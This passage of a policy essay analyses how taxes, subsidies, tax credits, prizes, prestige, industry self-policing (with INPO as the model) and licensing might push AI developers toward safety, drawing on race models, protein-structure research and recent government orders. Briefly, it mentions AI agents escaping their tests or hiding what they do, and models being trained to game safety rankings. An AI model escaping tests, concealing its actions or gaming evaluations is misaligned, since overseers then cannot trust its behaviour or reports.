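where *A* measures how easy safety is to achieve and *α* how quickly safety grows with computing power. Odds of 9 mean nine chances of avoiding a disaster for every chance of causing one, a probability of 90%.

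The most important number is *θ*, which measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If performance rises by 1% and the developer spends no more on safety, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about *θ*%. If customers buy only systems that are capable and safe, as they might with self-driving cars, *θ* could be low or even negative.

Suppose cheaper computing leads a developer to double its spending of computing power on both performance and safety. The odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2 to the power of *α − θβ*. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the results are:

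| *θ* | Chance of avoiding a disaster before | Chance after doubling both kinds of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 91% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 86% |
| 3 | 90% | 82% |

Real developers might change how they divide their computing power as it gets cheaper. Jensen and colleagues allow for this by using a computer to search for equilibria, and they find the same threshold. When the developers are identical, more expensive computing makes a disaster less likely if *θ* is greater than *α/β*, and cheaper computing does so if *θ* is smaller. This is a pattern from many numerical tests rather than a proof.

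A tax on all computing power could therefore backfire if safety isn't much harder to achieve in more capable systems, because developers would cut their safety research along with everything else. If safety is much harder to achieve in those systems, a general subsidy could backfire instead. Policymakers need some idea of *θ* to choose confidently between these policies, but Jensen and colleagues found far less research on how safety grows with computing power than on how performance does.

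The model doesn't include prestige, but it is easy to add. Jensen and colleagues set the prize for winning safely at 1. If a founder also values the credit for winning at 1, the prize is worth 2. Such a founder behaves like a profit-seeker who can buy computing at half price and expects to lose half as much in a disaster. A tax that doubled the price of computing would offset the founder's greater willingness to pay for it, but the founder would still worry less about a disaster than a profit-seeker would.

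### Subsidizing one developer

A government could instead subsidize one developer and hope that it wins safely. In Jensen and colleagues' model, this works if the subsidy is large enough that rivals practically can't compete. The favored developer can then stop worrying about them and spend its cheap computing power on safety. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because it intensifies the race but leaves rivals able to compete.

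Whether even a huge subsidy works depends on what the developer wants. One that wants money or credit for winning can stop hurrying once its rivals have no chance. But Jensen and colleagues point out that their result no longer strictly holds if developers value advanced AI for its own sake, even without competition. A founder driven by curiosity might use the subsidized computers to build the most capable system possible. A founder who wants to cure diseases with AI might also keep hurrying.

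If the government can fund only a moderate subsidy, it might want to help the developer that is better at improving performance. This can reduce the competitive pressure on the leader and let it spend more on safety. In the numerical examples, this is the best policy when *θ* is fairly high, but giving no subsidy is better when *θ* is very high. When *θ* is low and any developer could cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is safer, because a bigger gap would push the weaker one to cut corners on safety.

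In the model, subsidizing the developer that cares most about safety often reduces safety. Suppose one developer thinks a disaster would be very bad and its rival doesn't. Subsidizing the careful developer's computers puts pressure on the rival, which responds by taking more risks. The careful developer's extra safety spending may not make up for this. Subsidizing the reckless developer can be safer because it then has less need to take risks, and the careful one won't sacrifice as much safety to keep up.

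*Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, a blog post that explores the same model, suggests that this result may depend on assuming that any developer can cause a disaster, including those that lose the race. If only the winner can cause one, the careful developer's advantage should matter more. The post contrasts the model with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's, in which a team that can't win gives up.

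Developers may also disagree about how difficult safety is. Jensen and colleagues find that if only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is trivially easy, subsidizing its more worried rival is safer. This may not hold if the developers' beliefs differ only slightly. A government would therefore have to judge how far apart their beliefs are, and both developers would have a reason to exaggerate their worries to get the subsidy.

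### Tax credits for safety research

Current proposals mostly subsidize safety work rather than computing in general. This avoids some of the problems in Jensen and colleagues' model, but only if the tax authority can recognize safety work and the subsidy leads to more of it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes a 25% tax credit for companies that increase their spending on AI security and responsible development. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* would require companies to publish their findings, with some exceptions for security, and maintain a published policy for managing risk as their systems become more powerful. The credit would expire after ten years.

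To qualify for the credit, a company would have to spend more than it did the previous year. The amount it receives depends heavily on whether the credit applies to all its spending or only the increase. Suppose a company that spent $100 million last year spends $101 million this year. It would receive $250,000 if only the increase earns the credit, but $25.25 million if exceeding last year's total makes all its spending eligible. In the second case, it could cover the extra $1 million of work and spend the rest of the credit on a faster model.

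Paying only for the increase over the previous year's spending frees less money, but it also gives a weaker incentive than the 25% rate suggests. If the company raises its spending from $100 million to $140 million and keeps it there for five years, it spends an extra $200 million but receives only $10 million, all in the first year. The credit therefore covers 5% of the extra spending. The company could collect more by alternating between $100 million and $140 million, because each rise would earn another $10 million.

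Some increases in safety spending would also happen without the credit. A company whose whole budget doubles each year may double its safety spending without caring any more about safety. If it was going to spend $200 million on safety this year anyway, it would get $25 million for spending it had already planned. A company that spends all it can on winning the AI race would spend that money on the race too.

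Companies could also relabel ordinary work as safety work. ARI's list of eligible research includes data privacy, protection against unauthorized access, and better ways for people and AI to work together. Some of this is valuable, but companies already need to protect their models from theft and make their products easy to use. If a company moved $40 million of such work into the eligible category, it could claim $10 million without doing any new research. To prevent this, the tax authority would have to reclassify the previous year's spending in the same way.

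The duty to publish would help because outsiders could judge the quality of the research, and a company might forgo the credit rather than reveal valuable product secrets. But security exceptions would let it withhold some findings, and those might be the hardest for outsiders to check.

Yonathan Arbel and the tax expert Mirit Eyal also propose a tax credit. They take the idea partly from the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidized research on rare diseases. Arbel (2026) writes in *Catalytic Regulation* that hundreds of new drugs followed. Drug companies already had plenty of money, so Arbel thinks the Act's credit worked by changing how they spent it.

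Arbel thinks AI companies have the same problem. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the safety of superhuman AI. According to Arbel, the team ended up with 1% to 2%, and ARI notes that OpenAI disbanded it in less than a year. OpenAI was not short of money, so a credit would have worked only if it made safety a better use of computers than the alternatives.

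Suppose a research director can give a cluster that costs $100 million a year to either the capability team or the safety team. A 25% credit for safety research would save the company $25 million if the safety team got the cluster, which is enough to change the decision if the director was nearly undecided. But if giving it to the safety team would also delay the next model by three months, a founder who would pay $30 million to stay ahead of a rival would still choose the capability team, unless the safety research itself was worth at least $5 million more to the company.

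Another difference is that a regulator has to approve a drug before a company can sell it, which gives some assurance that the research produced something. Safety research has no equivalent test. Arbel acknowledges that many safety benchmarks closely track how capable a model is in general. A company could therefore earn credits for improving its scores on such benchmarks simply by building a more capable model.

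Arbel would deal with relabelling by having the tax authority require detailed records of safety work and draw on its experience of judging research claims. Arbel also argues that companies already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially if getting caught would harm their reputation.

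That answers the objection that companies would secretly spend safety money on capabilities. But a company can also relabel existing work as safety research by describing it in the most favorable way, and claim the credit openly.

### Rewarding customers and penalizing companies

Arbel calls this approach "catalytic regulation", which means using rewards to encourage safety while mandates have little political support. Besides the research credit, it includes a customer credit, which might refund businesses 10% of what they pay for AI services that an independent body has certified as safe. American customers of foreign developers would qualify only if those developers met the same standard.

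A tax credit for customers who buy certified products gives companies a reason to make the finished product safe, and they gain nothing by relabelling other research as safety research. If certification were demanding, a company that lost it would lose customers, and even a founder who cares only about winning needs revenue to pay for computers.

Every major developer could qualify for the credit without changing much. Customers who spent $10 billion on certified services would then get $1 billion from the government, and the lower price would encourage them to use more AI. The credit would increase the profits from winning the AI race and give developers more money to compete. Arbel proposes starting with common-sense requirements and updating them once or twice a year, but the companies would have a strong interest in keeping the updated requirements easy to meet.

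Arbel also suggests that governments favor safer developers when buying AI, and let developers patent safety techniques if they license them to everyone at a reasonable price. Licensing is less likely than a tax credit to reward ordinary product work labeled as safety, since rivals would have no reason to pay for it. It would also reward developers for what they discover rather than what they spend. But royalties could slow the spread of techniques that researchers would otherwise share for free, as Volvo did with its three-point seat belt.

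Arbel thinks the whole package is cheap and has little downside. Jensen and colleagues' results are a reason to be less confident, because a subsidy that frees up money or favors one developer can make a race more dangerous even if every developer claims it honestly.

Under Eyal and Arbel's plan, companies that endangered the public would also pay higher taxes and might have to return credits they had received. Repaying credits would do little on its own to deter a developer with billions in cash, since a company that had claimed $10 million a year for five years would owe only $50 million. The higher taxes would have to provide most of the deterrent.

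### Taxing computing but sparing safety

Authorities can tax computing power by counting chips or measuring how long a company uses them, without having to decide whether a piece of research is valuable. But a uniform tax also makes safety experiments more expensive, which is why it can backfire in Jensen and colleagues' model.

The obvious remedy is to exempt computing power used for safety. Their equation implies that this would be better than a uniform tax whenever *θ* is positive, because spending less on performance and spending more on safety both make a safe outcome more likely. Under a 50% tax on capability computing, a cluster that costs $100 million when used for safety would cost $150 million when used for capabilities. This gap is larger than the one ARI's credit creates, and the company gets no extra money for the race.

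However, the exemption brings back relabelling and makes it more profitable. If the company described half of a $1 billion training run as safety work, it would save $250 million. Some training runs do serve both purposes, since developers train the same model to be useful and to refuse dangerous requests. A simpler rule could tax all computing power and give every developer the same fixed allowance for safety research, with independent researchers checking how each developer used it. That would limit relabelling, but it would also reduce the reward for doing more safety research.

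The token taxes proposed by Irwin, Wu and Barez fall on the use of AI models. They make serving customers more expensive, which reduces the potential profit, but they don't directly change the cost of training. A laboratory with outside money could keep training new models and sell less access to them.

### What grants and prizes buy

A grant to an independent researcher is less likely than a corporate tax credit to free up money for the AI race, because the researcher has no frontier model to spend it on. If the grant pays for computing time on a shared public cluster, the funding agency can also see roughly how the researcher uses it.

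Directing researchers to a particular subject could still reduce the quality of their work. Myers compared 4,949 applications for NIH grants on subjects the agency had requested with 29,488 applications for ordinary grants. Winning either kind of grant tended to lead to publications in more frequently cited journals. The gain was 4% to 8% for ordinary grants and 2% to 18% for targeted ones, depending on the method. The difference between the two could be due to chance.

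So targeted grants didn't seem to produce worse research. Myers suggests that they may be worth their extra cost because they attract more productive scientists. This weakens the case for funding only enthusiasts, because a safety agency might do well to pay more if that attracts unusually good people. However, a journal's citation record is a poor guide to whether research prevents accidents, and AI safety researchers agree less than medical researchers do about what counts as a useful result.

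Cash prizes avoid some of this uncertainty by paying only for a result. They suit problems with a clear test of success, such as finding a way to make a model reveal a hidden instruction. A company can't win by relabelling last year's budget, although it can submit work it had already planned. But researchers have to pay for experiments before they know whether they will win, so a prize for work that needs expensive computers would mostly attract the companies that already own them. An agency that wanted independent researchers to compete would have to provide computing power as well as the prize.

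## Can prestige be made to depend on safety?

Scientists sometimes compete for cash prizes, but their main reward is credit from other scientists, and whoever publishes first usually gets most of it. If AI developers want similar recognition, changing what people admire might improve safety more than liability, taxes or subsidies would. The best evidence on how a race for credit affects people's work comes from biologists who map the shapes of proteins.

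### What a race for credit does to quality

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) model two scientists who may be working on the same project and can't see each other's progress. Each decides how long to work before publishing. Extra time makes the work better but raises the risk that the other will publish first. The total credit depends on the quality of the work and on the project's potential, meaning how much other scientists want the answer. Whoever publishes second gets a smaller share of the credit.

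Suppose a scientist can publish now for 70 units of credit or work another six months for 80. If she has a rival, publishing now gives her a 70% chance of being first, and waiting gives her a 40% chance. Her best choice depends on how much of the credit she would still get if she came second:

| Situation | Expected credit if she publishes now | Expected credit if she waits |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 70 | 80 |
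| Rival, and coming second earns 79% of the credit | 66 | 70 |
| Rival, and coming second earns 41% of the credit | 58 | 52 |
| Rival, and coming second earns nothing | 49 | 32 |

In practice, she can't be sure whether she has a rival. If coming second earns 41% of the credit, she should wait only when she thinks the chance of a rival is below about 63%. Projects with more potential attract more scientists, so rivals are more likely. Hill and Stein therefore predict that scientists will rush the projects with the most potential and do their lowest-quality work on them.

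Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, an archive where scientists deposit the protein structures they have worked out. To find a structure, a scientist usually grows crystals of the protein, records how they scatter X-rays, and fits a model of the molecule to the results. Spending longer on the crystals and the model tends to make the structure more accurate. The archive calculates or checks several measures of accuracy, so authors can't exaggerate them. Hill and Stein estimated each structure's potential by predicting how often other papers would cite it, using only facts known in advance, such as which organism the protein came from.

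Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than structures at the 10th. Scientists finished the high-potential structures more than two months sooner, and at a quality about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Quality also fell as potential rose among projects led by the same scientist, so the explanation can't just be that careless scientists choose high-potential projects.

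The quality gap might exist only because important proteins are harder to map. Adjusting for molecular size reduced the gap by only about 10%, but size doesn't capture everything that makes a protein difficult. Hill and Stein therefore looked at "structural genomics" groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to map a wide variety of proteins rather than win races. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than 80% for other scientists.

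Quality fell less steeply with potential in these groups than among other scientists, which difficulty alone would not explain. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. The groups also spent slightly longer on high-potential structures, while other scientists spent less time on them. On the least important proteins, where scientists had little reason to race, the groups and other scientists did work of similar quality.

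The groups tended to choose simpler proteins, so the comparison isn't perfect. In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those who expected to publish it in a top journal estimated a 72% chance of having a rival, compared with 57% for those who expected a mid-ranking journal. In the example above, that difference is enough to make the scientist stop waiting. In a separate question, those told that a rival was very likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely.

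However, they planned only 3.4% fewer quality checks, and some may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip any. Researchers in most of the other scientific fields in the survey gave similar answers.

In structural biology, other scientists later mapped many of the same proteins again and recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, and the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. If a developer rushes out a dangerous AI system, a more careful version three years later won't undo the harm.

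### What scientists lose by coming second

How much scientists rush should depend on what they think they will lose by coming second. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identified 1,611 races in which competing teams had finished the same protein structure before any of them made it public. The losers were 2.6% less likely to publish a paper and 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and their papers received 21% fewer citations.

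Scientists expect to lose much more than this. Hill and Stein asked 915 structural biologists about a hypothetical race and compared their answers with the archive:

| | What scientists expected | What the archive showed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a race between submission and publication | 25% | 3% |
| Chance that the loser still publishes | 66% | 85% |
| Citations the loser misses out on | 59% | 21% |

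The scientist in the earlier example would rush if she believed the 59% figure and wait if she knew the true one, even if she were certain to face a rival. Better information might reduce rushing without changing how journals award credit. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists think the consequences are catastrophic "when they're probably not."

Their fear has some basis, though. The archive figures cover teams that lost just before publication, but top journals rarely accepted papers from teams that had lost before submitting. Losing also reduced citations to scientists' later work by 17%, and by 32% for novices.

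Famous laboratories lose less by coming second. In races to solve a protein structure, a well-known laboratory that lost to an obscure one still received 53% of the two teams' citations, while an obscure laboratory that lost to a well-known one received 34%. A famous AI company might likewise keep most of the attention after releasing a model a few months late. But the first AGI would be a much bigger event than another protein structure, and people may remember only who built it.

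### Protecting the runner-up

Some journals have tried to reduce the penalty for publishing second. In *Beyond scoops to best practices*, Marder (2017) explained why *eLife* doesn't reject papers because a rival has recently published something similar. Marder wrote that many scientists know researchers who rushed out a study before running all the necessary controls. *PLOS Biology* adopted a similar policy in 2018, and its publisher later extended it to the other PLOS journals that select for novelty. Under the PLOS policy, a team that loses a race has six months to finish its work and submit it as if it were new.

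It isn't clear that the policy has made scientists work more carefully. PLOS's *The importance of being second* reports that editors found the losing papers thorough and of high quality. But editors would find this even if the policy had changed nobody's behavior, because careful teams are more likely to lose races to publish. The policy does seem to help the losers. In *Sometimes you're the scooper, and sometimes you get scooped*, Kim describes being very happy that *PLOS Biology* had accepted a paper by Jacob Corn, a rival Kim's team had beaten.

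*Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, by Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, offers some support from a simulation in which scientists choose how much data to collect and copy the strategies of successful colleagues. When priority brings large rewards, studies become smaller and less reliable. Protecting the runner-up reduces this effect. But one reviewer found the main results "a bit inevitable" given the assumptions, according to *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, a blog post about the research.

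In the simulation, larger rewards for negative results made research worse, because scientists could earn credit with small studies that were unlikely to find anything. If people admired AI companies for publishing reassuring safety tests, the companies could similarly earn prestige with weak tests, because outsiders can't easily tell a weak test that finds no danger from a strong one.

Hill and Stein describe an older remedy. Structural biologists once had a norm that if a team announced it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams would usually leave it to finish the work. The team could then take its time without losing the credit. The norm became too hard to enforce as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer.

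An AI company could register a new capability with a trusted outside body, receive credit from that date, and then spend months on testing. Credit for a discovery would then no longer depend on the release date. But companies would race to register, and customers would still prefer whichever company released its model first.

### How much credit would have to move?

Changing what earns credit could have a large effect on the founder who would pay $30 million to be first. Even under strict liability, this founder skips the tests because running them would let a rival release first.

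Suppose the rival won't test, and people divide their admiration between the first system and the first properly tested system. If each gets half the credit, the founder can earn credit worth $15 million with or without testing. The founder will then test, because testing gains $2 million overall ($15 million minus $13 million for the tests and expected damages), while skipping the tests loses $5 million ($15 million minus $20 million in expected damages).

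The founder tests whenever more than about 38% of the credit goes to the first tested system. Without liability, that threshold rises to about 63%, because skipping the tests no longer costs the founder money. Liability therefore reduces how much credit has to go to the first tested system, even when liability alone wouldn't persuade the founder to test.

### Rules that researchers resent and norms they share

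*On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of measures for getting AI researchers to choose safer designs. "Extrinsic" measures, such as regulations, taxes and subsidies, impose constraints or incentives on researchers whether or not they care about safety. "Intrinsic" measures make researchers want to choose safe designs. These include building social norms, finding messengers whom researchers respect, presenting safety in a more appealing way, and stigmatizing harmful work.

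Baum thinks most proposals neglect intrinsic measures, and that researchers' attitudes can also decide whether an extrinsic measure succeeds. Laws that require owners to clean up after their dogs generally work even though the authorities rarely enforce them. By contrast, some people believe a constitutional amendment against burning the American flag would lead to more flag burning, because it would turn the act into a protest against repression. AI researchers who saw a safety rule as an attack on their field might take pride in evading it.

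These examples illustrate the danger but don't show how likely it is. The flag-burning case is hypothetical, and AI companies have lawyers who will try to keep them from breaking the law in protest. Resentment seems more likely to affect things a regulator can't easily check, such as how hard researchers look for problems with their own model.

Prestige doesn't fit neatly into either of Baum's categories. A researcher who is careful only because it impresses colleagues doesn't value safety itself and may stop being careful when nobody is watching. But colleagues' disapproval is harder to dismiss than a regulator's, because it comes from people who understand the work and whose good opinion the researcher wants.

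### How American nuclear operators police each other

American nuclear power companies have used this kind of pressure for more than 40 years. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards. The companies responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO expects them to meet standards higher than the legal minimum, but it has no legal authority over them, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

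About every two years, INPO's staff and experts from other power companies inspect each plant. INPO scores the plant, and the company's chief executive personally receives the criticism, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, which reports 2010 testimony by Jim Ellis, then INPO's head. Claims Journal (2010) describes a compulsory meeting about these evaluations where executives have to answer for their poorly performing plants.

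Michael Morris, the chairman of one power company, said he always knew how its two Michigan reactors were doing but was less clear about its coal plants in Ohio. This suggests the meetings get chief executives' attention, which a laboratory's safety staff would also need.

If a company doesn't respond to criticism, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. Slides published by CSIS, a think tank in Washington, list shutdowns and changes of leadership among the possible results. During its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to close plants temporarily or delay opening them until they had fixed particular safety problems. A poor INPO score can bring a financial penalty as well as embarrassment, because the score influences what a plant pays the industry's mutual insurer.

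INPO keeps its reports confidential. Poor performers lose prestige among other nuclear executives, but the public may never find out. Secrecy probably makes companies more willing to discuss their mistakes, but it can also mean fewer public warnings. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, chose not to issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

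The industry's performance improved after 1979. A typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91% in 2010. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to an average of zero, and workers' routine exposure to radiation fell by a factor of six.

INPO can't take all the credit for this, since every plant belonged to it, so there is no outside group for comparison. In an interview for the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive gives most of the credit to the companies' own teams. Companies also had a strong financial reason to improve. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the same executive says that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

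A company that ignores its peers still has to deal with the regulator, the NRC, which inspects plants separately, can fine their owners, and decides who gets a license. NRC inspectors also read INPO's reports to make sure that companies have told the NRC about any significant safety problem. Even so, the NRC's chair told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive" than the NRC's own.

Nuclear companies gave INPO this much power over them because an accident at one plant can ruin the whole industry. Such a shared risk isn't always enough to make an industry police itself well. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, had spent years resisting a rule requiring every offshore company to have a complete safety management system. INPO, by contrast, doesn't lobby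 for its members. The commission concluded that industry self-policing can supplement government regulation but can't replace it.

AI companies also share a reputation, since a disaster caused by one of them could lead to strict rules for all of them. But they compete much more directly than most power companies did in 1979, when each typically had a monopoly in its own area. A power company could lend its best engineers to inspect a plant in another state without losing any customers. If OpenAI's researchers inspected Anthropic's unreleased model, they might learn how to beat it.

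INPO may also have less influence over newcomers to the nuclear industry. Even some of its first members, who had all just lived through Three Mile Island, challenged it during its first five years. In April 2026, only one of nine companies in a government program for new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's program for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later, and Oklo, which Sam Altman supports, hoped to join within the year. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers tend to see INPO as red tape because they haven't experienced its benefits.

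### A scientist in disgrace

Scientists can also punish colleagues by withdrawing their respect. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to protect them from HIV. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him for exposing the children to unknown risks. His university fired him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, or about $430,000. The court found that he had broken the rules in pursuit of fame and profit.

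If He Jiankui wanted his peers' admiration, the threat of losing it did not stop him, possibly in part because he expected them to change their minds. In a video about the gene-edited twins, he recalled the panic over the first baby born by in vitro fertilization, a procedure that is now routine. A founder who cares about how history will remember them could likewise expect approval later and ignore everyone who objects today.

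Scientists also intervened too late. Several American researchers knew something about his plans before he announced the births, but none stopped him. To prevent such an experiment, colleagues would have to object before it starts, as INPO's inspectors do when they ask a company to delay opening a plant. At an AI company, staff or outside evaluators would have to see the plans for a dangerous training run before it begins.

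He Jiankui's disgrace may have deterred other scientists, but we can't tell how much of any deterrent effect came from stigma, because he also lost his job and went to prison. The scandal also made him one of the world's best-known biologists. After his release in 2022, he returned to research and attracted a large following online.

### Safety rankings and a letter from employees

The *AI Safety Index*, which the Future of Life Institute has published since 2024, is the closest thing AI companies have to INPO's scores. A panel of experts grades the companies on areas such as risk assessment and governance. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from superhuman AI.

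In the index's December 2025 edition, Anthropic got another C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each moved up one step. These higher grades are weak evidence that the index made the companies safer. The graders rely on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so a company can improve its grade by publishing a policy it already had. The criteria also changed between editions, and companies may have had other reasons to improve.

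The index differs from INPO's scores in three ways that probably weaken it. Its graders can't inspect the laboratories. A low grade doesn't raise a company's insurance premium. And the grades come from a group that campaigns for strict regulation, whose criticism a chief executive can dismiss more easily than criticism from other chief executives. But the grades are public, so customers and job applicants can use them.

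Employees are harder for a founder to ignore, because they are often the people the founder most wants to impress and the founder can't build the next model without them. In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees signed "Pacing the Frontier," an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the call, according to Axios.

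The letter may have made it easier for these leaders to speak out, since they could no longer assume that their staff wanted maximum speed. But they may have had other reasons, such as the attack on Hugging Face that July. It is also hard to find a change in what the companies did. The White House accord that several of them signed at the end of September doesn't limit their speed.

The letter put little pressure on any single company to slow down, because its signers asked the government to act. A founder could agree fully and keep racing in the meantime. Stronger evidence of influence would be a laboratory that delayed a model after its researchers objected, or one that lost good applicants because of a poor safety record and then changed its practices.

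### Why capability attracts more admiration

People can see what a new model can do on the day it is released, but they can't see a disaster that careful testing prevented. This makes it hard to give safety much of the credit, even if everyone wants to.

Nuclear operators partly avoid this problem because small failures happen often enough to count. When reactors shut themselves down seven times a year, INPO could tell which plants were improving without waiting for a meltdown. AI companies could count incidents in which agents escape their tests or hide what they are doing. But a public ranking based on these counts would reward companies that searched less carefully or reported less. If, as California alleges, OpenAI kept most of its incidents from the public, it might have looked safer than a rival that disclosed its own. INPO reduces this temptation by keeping its reports confidential,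 and its inspectors can check a company's account of what happened.

Companies can also train models to do well on whatever tests a ranking uses. Independent evaluators could keep some tests secret and change them regularly, though they would need access to models before release. Even measures that nobody can manipulate may not be enough to stop companies from rushing. Structural biologists have good measures of quality and still rush, because being first brings them more credit than a slightly better structure.

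Warnings about danger can add to a developer's prestige, because a company that says its model is too dangerous to release also implies that the model is extremely powerful. If the company then delays the release to make the model safer, everyone else may benefit too. But if it gets the same attention and releases the model anyway, the warning has served only as advertising.

To make prestige depend on safety, critics have to withhold something a developer wants, as well as express disapproval. Researchers could refuse to work for a reckless laboratory, and conferences could refuse to honor its results. The press is less likely to cooperate, because a reckless breakthrough is a bigger story than a cautious one. Press coverage won't matter much to a founder who wants the respect of a few hundred experts, but it may satisfy one who just wants to be famous.

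Changing what people admire would have even less effect on researchers motivated purely by curiosity, because they get what they want from training the model, whatever their colleagues think of it.

Few scientists may be that indifferent to recognition. Hill and Stein found that scientists put more people on structures likely to attract citations, and take this as evidence that scientists don't just follow their interests. But purely curious scientists may be overrepresented among those willing to continue a project their colleagues despise. Colleagues could still stop them by denying them jobs or access to a large computing cluster, though this would work by making the experiment impossible, not by shaming the researcher.

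## Which controls work whatever the developer wants?

A researcher who doesn't care about money or reputation still needs computers. A government can withhold them, or make it illegal to train or release a model without permission. Even a founder who would pay any fine to be first can't buy chips if nobody is allowed to sell them. But a government can enforce these limits only if it can detect violations, and AI developers control much of the information it relies on to do so.

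### Limits compared with taxes

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked whether a regulator who doesn't know how much an activity is worth to a firm should tax the activity or limit it. The regulator can't be sure how much of the activity the firm will do under a tax, or what the firm gives up under a limit.

Suppose the first unit of capability research is worth *θ* to a laboratory, and each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before. The expected harm added by each unit starts near zero and rises by *h* with each further unit. Research should stop when the next unit would add as much harm as it is worth, which happens at *θ/(1 + h)* units. The regulator knows only that *θ* is equally likely to be 18 or 22.

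| | Right amount of research | Amount under the best limit | Amount under the best tax | Average loss from the limit | Average loss from the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rises steeply (*h* = 4) | 3.6 or 4.4 | 4 | 2 or 6 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| Harm rises slowly (*h* = 0.25) | 14.4 or 17.6 | 16 | 14 or 18 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

When harm rises steeply, the right amount is nearly the same whatever *θ* is, so a limit can't be far wrong, but a tax can produce far too much research or far too little. When harm rises slowly, the right amount depends mostly on what research is worth, which the laboratory knows better than the regulator. In general, the tax does better than the limit by

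*σ²(c − h)/2c²*,

where *σ²* is the variance of *θ* (4 in this example) and *c* is how quickly the value of research falls (here 1). The limit is therefore better whenever *h* is greater than *c*.

Weitzman assumed that whatever a firm gives up is a loss to society. But when a founder gives up the credit for being first, society doesn't lose it, because somebody else will get it. Suppose the regulator knows that the first unit of research has a commercial value of 18, but thinks there is an even chance that the founder also values the credit from each unit at 4. If *h* is 4, the right amount of research is 3.6 units whether or not the founder values credit, and the regulator can achieve it by setting a limit of 3.6. Under the best tax, a founder who wants only profit stops at 1.6 units and one who also wants credit continues to 5.6. Each misses the right amount by 2 units, and the average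 loss is 10.

If *h* is only 0.25, each still misses by 2 units under the best tax, but the average loss is 2.5. So uncertainty about how much a founder wants prestige favors a limit over a tax in both cases, and this uncertainty matters most when harm rises steeply.

Similarly, the two-stage approval that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend works even if the regulator doesn't know what developers believe. They also cite Farhi and Gabaix, who show that limits can work better than taxes when some people are more attentive to taxes than others.

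Nobody has measured how steeply the harm from AI research rises. The rise could be very steep if the danger jumps once AI systems do most of the research themselves. The example also assumes that everyone obeys the limit. At the limit of 3.6 units, a little more research is worth 14.4 per unit to the profit-seeker and 18.4 to the glory-seeker, so the glory-seeker, who most needs restraining, also has more to gain by cheating.

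### Permission to release a model

Under a licensing system, a developer can't release a model until the government approves it. A release is public, so the government can easily see whether a developer has broken this rule. Judging whether the model is dangerous is much harder, because it requires skilled testers and early access.

A founder who didn't care about money could get round the rule by not selling the model. The laboratory could still study it and use it to build the next one, which might be all that a curious researcher wants. Or the founder could publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, letting anyone run a copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they do this. The government could then punish the founder but couldn't recall the model.

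The US government can block a model quickly, and its order doesn't let the developer pay and carry on, as a fine would. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an order to cut off access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreigners, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that the company disagreed but was disabling both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

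Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. On June 26 he let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again. The government then lifted the remaining controls, and access began returning on July 1, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

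This is good evidence that a government can take a product off the market, but weak evidence that it can stop research. As Anthropic described the order, American employees could still use both models, and the company could still train another.

The order also affected OpenAI, which it didn't cover. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. The government approved a broad launch by July 8.

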